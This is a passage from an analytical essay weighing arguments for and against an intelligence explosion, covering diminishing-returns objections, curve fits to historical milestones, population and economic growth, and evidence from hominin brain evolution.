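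Software could also improve while the number of chips stayed the same. Thorstad suspects there may be little room for this, because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time. He doesn't measure how close these methods are to the best possible performance.

### Intelligence that rises more slowly than computing

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

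The reply is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Ord noted that a linear rise in a chess player's Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which first appeared after his paper, has grown exponentially for several years, though it does not directly measure intelligence either.

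The objection is also weaker against an explosion in the number of AI researchers than against one in their intelligence. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of a system, even if doubling one copy's computing power would barely improve it. But the extra copies help only with problems that a system of that intelligence can solve.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom leave unproved

Thorstad uses these objections to test two well-known arguments for an explosion. Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which he supported by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest years of computing can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also assumes, without showing it, that design ability rises with intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but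 could not have designed a computer.

Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. He gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. According to Thorstad, three of them describe plausible improvements, such as larger training datasets, but don't show that these would continue for long enough. The other two, he says, restate the hope that one clever insight, or a shift to general reasoning, would be enough.

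Bostrom also appeals to history, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence, the growth exponent is 2. Thorstad objects that research effort on chips rose 18-fold.

Thorstad is right about the effort, but correcting for it changes Bostrom's model less than he suggests. If chip density stands for intelligence, the figures from Bloom and colleagues reduce the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, and the model still has a finite-time singularity. Thorstad's argument also depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of density adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the model would not even produce exponential growth. The disagreement is therefore about how the ability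 to design AI grows as hardware improves, which neither Thorstad nor Bostrom has measured.

### Whether a mind can improve without its surroundings

Thorstad grants his opponents the assumption that intelligence is a property of a single machine. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, rejected it in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a mind works only together with a body, an environment and a culture that suit it. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing or mathematics to learn. In Chollet's view, civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, and a better brain would be one more part of that system.

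Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that most of those possible problems contain no pattern, unlike the real world. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next throw as 151/227, or about two in three. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but it would miss a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. The person's method is more general in a useful sense, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine's method from being more general still.

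Chollet argued that if brains alone determined what people could achieve, those with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little about what a very different mind could do by comparing people. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone. But Go has exact rules, and a program can simulate as many games as it needs. Chollet's emphasis on the environment is more convincing in fields such as medicine, where nobody can simulate the world so easily.

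Language models have weakened his point about culture. Training gives them a large share of the knowledge people have written down, even though they have no childhood or body. But they may still lack knowledge that people pass on through practice, like much of what the manioc cooks knew.

In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet says that any problem-solving process can be accelerated, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He thinks this is why science has made roughly linear progress while its resources have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but he blames badly run institutions and doubts that a single machine would have the same problem. He adds that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks.

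### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a reply to Kurzweil called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

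Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of neuroscience, where they say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find.

*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. AI Impacts objected that Allen offered no measure of progress in brain science or AI, so nobody could tell whether slow progress would still bring the singularity by 2045.

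AI developers have since made a lot of progress by the third route, and they often cannot explain how the neural networks they train work. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves had insisted that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. The AI of 2026 is strong evidence against that premise. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, but AI developers have made progress without waiting for that field to advance.

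### S-curves and counts of papers

Other sceptics accept that AI has improved quickly but think it is following an S-curve. Kurzweil uses S-curves too, but he expects a new one to begin whenever an old one flattens. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add several S-curves together and try to work out where AI is on the latest one. Each curve has the logistic form

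L(t) = A/(1 + e^(−(t − M)/W)),

where A is the ceiling, M is the date of fastest growth and W sets how gradual the curve is.

Jin and colleagues fitted this model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems up to 2023 and found three waves, centred on 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third has a ceiling of about 1,665 systems and a W of 4.33 years. A similar fit to the number of AI papers also showed the fastest growth around 2024. They conclude that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

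These data can't support that conclusion, because counts of systems and papers do not measure capability. A model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would count the same as a minor chatbot. Companies could release fewer but much more capable models. The number of papers depends on funding and fashion, and researchers can write more of them without discovering more.

A good fit to past data cannot show whether growth is about to slow down or speed up. The data stop in 2023, before the supposed midpoint, and the early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The three-wave model accounts for 99.96 per cent of the variation in the number of systems, against 94.5 per cent for a simple exponential, but it has ten adjustable numbers. The log-periodic power law, a formula economists use to describe bubbles in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, did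 almost as well, at 99.95 per cent.

A slowdown would not be visible yet either, because on their figures the number of new systems a year would fall only from about 96 at the peak in 2024 to 89 at the end of 2026, and then to fewer than 30 in 2035. The S-curve view could still be right about capability, but testing that would require a measure of what AI can do.

### What sceptics can still argue in 2026

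Some sceptical forecasts now look wrong. In 2017 Chollet fairly described existing AI systems as extremely specialised, but he also wrote that civilisation would develop superhuman AIs over centuries. Nine years later, the same general-purpose models write software and help to solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations. His remark that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920 is also out of date. These failures weaken the idea that human ability is a natural ceiling, but not the arguments from diminishing returns, bottlenecks or physical limits, because machines could pass humans in many fields and then improve only gradually.

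In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) has since made the narrower claim that large-scale pretraining has stopped improving "true generalization", by which he means the ability to infer rules and learn new skills efficiently in unfamiliar situations. Later progress does not clearly refute this, since much of it came from a different stage of training.

In the later stage of training, developers now give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever reasoning leads to correct ones. This works very well for code and mathematics. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this success does not show that models are improving at the other things they would need to improve themselves, such as choosing what to investigate.

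He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback.

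That result describes particular models, and newer models have overcome many earlier weaknesses. Much of AI research is also easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. But if judgement about which questions to pursue takes people a tenth of total research time, automating everything else would make research at most ten times faster. Further acceleration would require AI to improve at that judgement too.

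## Whether the long record shows growth heading towards a singularity

Kurzweil and his critics both appeal to the past. Kurzweil believes that an acceleration has been under way for billions of years and that AI will continue it, while Thorstad doubts that such growth lasts. Some researchers have tested for acceleration by listing the major events of evolution and history and measuring the gaps between them. Others have estimated how many people were alive at various dates and how much they produced. Both methods have produced formulas that reach infinity this century, and one of the predicted dates has just passed.

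### A formula for milestones

Kurzweil took one of his 2005 charts from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had published a list of "canonical milestones" in 2002. Kurzweil's version has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to about 1995. They include the first mammals (210 million years ago), the first stone tools (2.2 million), agriculture (11,000) and the Industrial Revolution (225 years ago). Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential.

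The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's, and presented it in 2003. Panov divided one by the number of years to the next event, which turns a gap of 200 years into a rate of 0.005 events a year. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, did the same with Modis's list and searched for the curve that fitted best. It was

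rate = 2.054/(2029 − year).

This formula accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, while the best exponential curve accounts for only 28 per cent. In the formula, the rate grows hyperbolically, with a growth exponent of 2, and has a finite-time singularity in 2029. Kurzweil therefore seems to have misdescribed his own chart. Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027.

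| Date | Time to the next milestone, Modis's list | Time to the next milestone, Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 970,000 years | 1.2 million years |
| 1529 | 243 years | 281 years |
| 2019 | 4.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Early December 2026 | 1 year | 13 days |

The figures for 1529 are reasonable, since Modis put a little over 300 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, but the recent figures are not. The last milestone on Modis's list is in 1995, and the formula for the list puts the next four in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the summer of 2026. Panov's curve implies an event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution every two weeks in December 2026. This autumn's AI proofs are remarkable, but they do not come close to that.

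In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis revisited his forecasts after twenty years. An exponential trend had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. Someone determined to find milestones for those dates probably could, which points to a weakness in the whole method.

### How choosing events can produce the formula

The 99.9 per cent fit may only reflect how people choose events, rather than a law of nature. Suppose someone picks events so that each is about half as far from a later reference date as the previous one. If an event happened x years before that date, the next happened x/2 years before it, so the gap between them is x/2 years. The rate of events is one divided by the gap, or 2/x. This is Korotayev's formula with a constant of 2 instead of 2.054, and it follows from the spacing, whatever the events are.

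The events do not have to be regularly spaced to give a close fit. If each event is q times closer to the reference date than the one before, the constant is q/(q − 1), which is 2.25 when q is 1.8 and 1.67 when q is 2.5. A list of 27 events in which q varied at random between 1.4 and 3 would typically still give a fit of about 99.8 per cent. The rates span more than eight orders of magnitude, so errors of 20 or 30 per cent hardly affect the fit.

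People have a reason to choose events this way, since they know more about recent times and divide them more finely. Modis's dates are generally averages of several events. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over some 200 million years. But near the end of the list, radio and cars share one milestone, and the transistor and nuclear energy share another only 50 years later.

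The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed the same pattern in his own field. He listed as breakthroughs in computing the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable design about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines of the 1930s about a century after that, and the web in 1990. He extrapolated to another radical change by 2015 and a convergence between 2030 and 2040. But in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he also asked whether the apparent acceleration might be a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events.

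In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin making the same chart in 1800 and argues that he would have found a singularity that year. That would be true if Franklin had picked events 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before his own time. A list of events made in 1800 could test whether the trend is real, though nobody seems to have left a suitable one. A real trend towards 2029 would already have pointed to 2029, while one produced by the choice of events would have pointed to roughly the list-maker's own day.

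### Two lists with no source in common

Korotayev has many complaints about the dates and the choice of events on both lists. He began to take the lists seriously only when he found that they gave nearly the same curve, even though Modis and Panov had worked separately and from different sources. Modis relied on Western works in English. Panov used 30 sources, none of which Modis had used; 18 were Russian works and nine were translations into Russian.

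The lists also differ. Panov has 20 entries and Modis has 27, and the two men give the same name and date to only one event, the origin of life. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, with few close matches.

This rules out copying but not a shared habit, because Russian and Western historians both know more about recent centuries than about remote ones. The spacing of the events also makes the similar constants less surprising. Any 20 to 27 events spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the distant origins on these lists and the 1990s will each be between 2.1 and 2.7 times as recent as the one before, which gives a constant between about 1.6 and 1.9.

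The agreement on the date is weaker evidence still. If the singularity in Modis's series moved from 2029 to 2045, the formula's rate at the Renaissance would change by less than 3 per cent, and earlier rates would change even less. The actual gaps typically differ from the formula by about a fifth, so the date depends almost entirely on the three gaps that follow the milestones of 1775, 1900 and 1950. The last two gaps are 50 and 45 years, so the pace barely increased. Panov, using another method on his own list, had put the singularity in 2004.

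A better test needs a quantity that researchers can count without first deciding which events were important. World population is one, at least in principle.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known formula for population comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, who fitted it to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist, reasoned that most animals reproduce less successfully as they become crowded, because they compete for food. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at supporting itself. The formula was

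population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve," von Foerster said. "They will be squeezed to death." According to TIME, he did not really expect an infinite population.

Korotayev uses a rounded version, 215 billion/(2027 − year), which fits estimates from the year 1000 to 1970 closely. The table compares both versions with United Nations estimates, in billions.

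| Year | Original formula | Korotayev's version | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.8 |

Accounts disagree about when the formula failed because there are two versions of it. Korotayev dates the break to the early 1970s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the original schedule in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) has population falling behind from about 1993. The change appears sooner in the growth rate than in the total population. The rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, while the original formula required 3.7 per cent by 2000 and 14 per cent by 2020. For the day before doomsday, that formula gave a population of about 60 trillion, but the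 actual figure was a little over 8 billion.

The formula's precise date was less certain than it looked, even before the formula failed. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well if the exponent changes to match.

### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev's equation for milestones has the same form as this formula for population, and he thinks they describe two sides of one process. Population stopped following its hyperbola decades before the singularity it predicted and moved onto an S-shaped curve. He therefore reads the dates of 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turning point, after which change will slow over the long term. He thinks the slowdown has already begun.

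He cites others who reached similar conclusions. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko calculated a singularity date of 1981 and treated the period since then as a slowdown. Modis put the fastest growth in complexity around 2000. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural process that grows exponentially eventually turns out to be following an S-curve. His S-curve places the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

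Korotayev is right that a growth formula reaching infinity shows only that the formula will stop working, which leaves open what will replace it. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and scientific discovery need not slow for the same reason. The milestone lists cannot settle the question because they end in the 1990s. If the AI of 2026 counts as a milestone, it came seven years earlier than Modis's S-curve predicts, but there is no agreed rule for deciding whether it counts.

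### From people to ideas to more people

Von Foerster's formula described a pattern. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer gave it a mechanism and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. His argument has three steps:

- Each person has some chance of a useful idea, and everybody can use an idea once someone has had it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, N.
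- For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. When better methods produced more food, more children survived until everyone was poor again. Population therefore grew about as fast as technology allowed.
- Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, so that dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant.

This is the standard growth equation with an exponent of 2, and its solution is a hyperbola like von Foerster's. In this loop, more people produce more ideas, those ideas increase the food supply, and more food supports more people.

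Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The ranking fits the theory, though the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

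### Steps or a smooth curve

Economists have since studied total output, because population no longer tracks what people can do. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses a data series for the world economy that goes back two million years. Robin Hanson argues that the economy has almost always grown exponentially, but that a few times a much faster growth mode has replaced the old one. He combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which allows each change to be sudden or gradual. A large a makes the economy switch sharply to whichever mode is bigger, and an a near zero makes the change slow. He finds a sharp change to farming (a = 2.4) and a very gradual one to industry (a = 0.094).

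| What grows | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

If another growth mode arrives and is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast rate, but he accepts that a faster mode may not be possible. One more mode would not produce a finite-time singularity. If modes kept arriving in this pattern, however, one that doubled the economy every two weeks would last a few months and the next less than a day. Infinitely many modes would then fit into a finite time, an outcome Hanson does not expect.

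The forecast depends on a growth rate that the industrial economy has not yet reached. World output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, three times as long as the 6.3 years in the table. Hanson's explanation is that the economy is still going through a slow transition. That may be right, but then the calculation for the next mode starts from an extrapolated growth rate.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a single smooth law to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In that time, output grew from $1.6 billion a year, produced by 4 million people at $400 each, to $74 trillion. Roodman lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes later. His estimates correspond to a growth exponent of about 1.55.

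Repeated runs of Roodman's model give very different histories. In one that he plots, the economy explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it has still not done so by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. A rough check gives a similar answer. With an exponent of 1.55, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last, so after a doubling of 19 years, all the remaining doublings would take another 41 years in total, ending in 2060.

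In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes after 2019 is 1 in 10^69. This assumes the model is correct, which his own tests give reasons to doubt. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Output at the last four data points, all since 1990, was low relative to the simulations. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

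Hanson's modes fit that suddenness better. A sum of four exponentials missed the data by an average of 1.8 per cent on his measure, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, compared with only two or three for a simple hyperbola. With so few transitions in the record, it is hard to tell a series of distinct growth modes from a single uneven acceleration.

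Roodman also built models with several inputs, which show why growth accelerates so easily. Suppose an economy uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output. If the first three inputs double, there are in effect two economies and output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output ninefold, from 4 to 36. Standard growth theory usually avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is. Roodman finds that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research.

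When he included in his model natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable, and he takes the model to mean that output could either soar or crash.

### How good the early numbers are

All these models depend on figures for periods that left very few records. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines where the figures come from. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before modern times, and the best-grounded data sets were at least weakly in tension with it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend that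 began with the first farmers.

A simple calculation shows that much depends on a single figure. In Kremer's series, world population is about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,140 years |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

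With the standard figure for AD 1, growth speeds up afterwards, as the hyperbola requires. If the true figure was 50% higher, growth slowed down instead. Errors of that size are quite possible.

Garfinkel also questions the mechanism in Kremer's model. With more recent data for one of its quantities, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. He suspects that it exaggerates how much early growth came from new ideas, since farmers could also produce more by clearing land or adopting crops from elsewhere.

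The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but replied that discarding them changes little. Growth since 1500 has clearly accelerated, and he thinks a series of separate exponentials fits that period badly. He also thinks the idea that growth rises continuously, with random shocks, is simpler than the idea that it jumped twice. Garfinkel gives more weight to historians' accounts of how differently foraging, farming and industrial societies work.

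Christiano's point about simplicity has some force, but Roodman's nineteenth-century results weaken it, because the simple model failed just where the data become good. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right. Growth certainly accelerated over the whole period, since an economy that had always doubled every 19 years would have grown from $1.6 billion to its present size in about three centuries. But the record cannot establish a formula precise enough to extrapolate.

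### Why the acceleration stopped

The doubling time of the world economy stopped falling around 1960. *1960*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, draws on a conversation with Christiano and attributes this change to a break in Kremer's loop.

The loop could not have continued for ever, because people can have children only so fast. If every couple raised six children to adulthood, the population would triple each generation, a growth rate of about 4.5 per cent a year. The growth rate in von Foerster's formula passes that level in 2004, so the formula would have failed by then even if nobody had wanted a smaller family.

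In fact it failed earlier. Once output grew faster than population could, income per person began to rise. Alexander thinks this started in England in about 1650 and spread. As people became better off, they began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Extra output went into machines and comfort instead of more people. As he puts it, "tractors can't invent things". A tractor does the work of many farm labourers, but none of the thinking they or their children might have done.

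This explanation is plausible but incomplete. After 1960, the number of researchers in rich countries kept growing much faster than the population because a larger share of people went to university. If new ideas had remained as easy to find, the additional researchers alone should have kept growth accelerating for a while. Instead, growth stopped accelerating, which suggests that the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Bloom and colleagues measured, also contributed.

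### Whether automated researchers would restore it

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If money can buy software that does research, then more output pays for more research, which produces more ideas and so more output, without requiring population growth. Alexander points out that the software would not need to be much smarter than a human, as long as it could do research and more money bought more of it. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

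Each cycle of the new loop would also be much shorter, since in the old loop a larger harvest took about twenty years to produce an adult with ideas. If the new loop closes, growth could therefore accelerate far faster than in Kremer's data. Dates such as 2029 or 2047 come from fitting the old loop, so they would not predict when this would happen.

Closing the loop is not enough to make growth accelerate, however. Kremer assumes that a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage whether they live in the Stone Age or today. If ideas get harder to find, the returns to research effort, r, must also exceed 1. Ancient population figures do not show what r is for software, because farmers who learned to grow more wheat faced different problems from engineers who train neural networks.

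## What the evolution of the human brain shows about returns to intelligence

Over several million years, natural selection turned an ape-sized brain into a human one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses this history to judge whether each improvement to a mind is harder to find than the last. Critics reply that the difference between humans and apes comes mostly from culture and much less from brains.

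### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has four steps:

- Natural selection worked in the same basic way throughout hominin evolution. Nothing as fundamental as the origin of sexual reproduction changed how it operated.
- Brains kept improving, and later improvements did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. Yudkowsky counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.
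- A slow process without foresight therefore kept finding worthwhile improvements up to the human level. Nobody knows of a reason why the difficulty should rise steeply just beyond it.
- Selection improved hominin brains from outside, at its own pace. A mind that redesigns itself would work faster as it improved, so its progress should accelerate.

In the growth equation, whether capability reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the size of the returns. Suppose that capability A rises in a straight line under constant selection. If the mind then does the selecting itself, at a rate proportional to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA, which is exponential growth, with p = 1 and no finite-time singularity. Now suppose that A equals P², where P is the total selection so far. Each further unit of selection adds about 2√A, so if the mind supplies selection in proportion to A, dA/dt is proportional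 to A^1.5. With p = 1.5, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Yudkowsky describes the returns in the hominin record as linear or moderately superlinear, which allows for either steady or intensifying selection on brains. In his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he argued that selection had not sped up and that each improvement had opened the way to the next. A better grasp of other individuals might have led to language, for example, and language to politics. By 2013 he thought that selection on brains had almost certainly intensified, because hominins increasingly competed by outwitting one another. Stronger selection would explain the acceleration even if returns were only linear, and growth would then be exponential.

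His case for an explosion would then rest mainly on how much faster design is than natural selection. Most helpful mutations disappear before they can spread, and the rest spread slowly. By his figures, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent reproductive advantage has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population.

The evidence that returns did not diminish is rough. Yudkowsky points to tools, campfires, the shape of the throat and a graph of brain size. Whether brain growth sped up or slowed down depends on the measure. If we date each species to the middle of its range, average brain volume grew by about 220 millilitres per million years from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster*, and by about 300 from *Homo ergaster* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. In percentage terms, growth slowed from about 44 to 34 per cent per million years.

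Yudkowsky also argues that humans would have rivals if each step toward human intelligence had been much harder than the last. Chimpanzees would have had time to catch up, he says, and would now use some simple form of language. But modern humans did once have rivals, including the large-brained Neanderthals, and may have no close ones today because they displaced or absorbed them.

### Larger brains and the returns to brain size

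Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work, although human brains are three to four times as large. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough for human intelligence, evolution could have produced humans much sooner.

His point about brain size comes from economics. The body could use the brain's energy for its immune system instead. In a species close to equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much to reproductive success in one organ as in another. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking added little to reproductive success, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere in the body, and brains would shrink. Similarly, someone whose rooms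 are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient light bulbs.

Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that better ways of thinking made a larger brain more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

This reasoning concerns the value of brain tissue, so it cannot measure how much intelligence a given increase in brain size adds. It also combines two returns: the improvement in thinking from a larger brain, and the increase in surviving children from better thinking. Yudkowsky does not estimate either one, but he concludes that hominins never needed exponentially larger brains to keep improving. This counts against the view that AI will need exponentially more hardware for each gain.

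Another possible explanation for the growth of hominin brains is that meat and cooking provided more usable energy. This energy could have supported larger brains even if additional tissue was becoming less valuable. The benefits of larger brains must still have outweighed their drawbacks, but brain growth alone does not show that better ways of thinking raised the returns to additional tissue.

### Whether brains grew steadily

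Tattersall holds that hominin brains grew mostly in jumps that coincided with new species. If he is right, much of the change could have come from one species replacing another, which makes it harder to treat hominin evolution as steady selection producing steady improvement.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Did the human brain evolve in sudden leaps as current theories suggest?* summarises a 2024 study in which Thomas Püschel and colleagues examined fossils from the past seven million years. They found that brains grew gradually within species, fastest of all in Neanderthals, rather than in sudden leaps. The answer depends partly on how researchers classify skulls. Dividing them among many short-lived species makes growth appear as steps between species, while assigning the same skulls to a few long-lived species makes it appear gradual within each. Gradual growth fits Yudkowsky's argument better,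 but it does not show when brains began to work differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether and when brains shrank after their Upper Palaeolithic peak. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago. Based on a comparison with ants, they suggested that brains shrank because members of a complex society can rely on what others know. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the skulls in 2022 and found no such decline. They noted that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, which left few from the period in question. DeSilva's group replied that brains had certainly shrunk and that only the date and the cause remained open.

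Yudkowsky allows that human brains may have shrunk recently. If they did, either extra brain tissue came to add less to thinking, or extra thinking came to add less to reproduction. People need not have become less intelligent, because a more efficient brain can do the same work at a smaller size. But the returns to brain size would have fallen while human power was growing fastest, which favours culture as the explanation for that growth.

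### Selection in the past ten thousand years

Genes can change how a brain works without changing its size, so recent selection matters too. In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues reported that human evolution had sped up enormously. They searched the DNA of 270 people for variants within long stretches of identical DNA. These stretches are a sign of recent selection, because a helpful mutation that spreads quickly carries the neighbouring DNA with it, and the reshuffling of genes in each generation gradually breaks the stretch up.

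They found so many of these stretches that they estimated the recent rate of adaptive change at about a hundred times the long-run rate. They attributed this to population growth, since ten times as many people produce ten times as many mutations, some of them useful. This is the genetic counterpart of Kremer's claim that more people have more ideas. But the method detects recent selection much more easily than old selection. In 2011 Ryan Hernandez and colleagues found that few mutations had swept quickly through the whole species in the past 250,000 years.

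The hundredfold figure was a possible problem for Yudkowsky, because it could mean that evolution had needed far more selection for each gain. He replied that much of the change probably concerned milk, wheat and skin colour. He also argued that returns could not have fallen far, because mutations with tiny advantages hardly ever spread. Reducing a mutation's advantage from 3 to 0.3 per cent reduces its chance of spreading from 6 to 0.6 per cent.

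That calculation concerns reproductive advantage, which can stay high even as improvements in intelligence get smaller. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen if everyone preferred the most intelligent available mate. Culture could have the same effect, because a slightly better learner benefits more when there is more worth learning.

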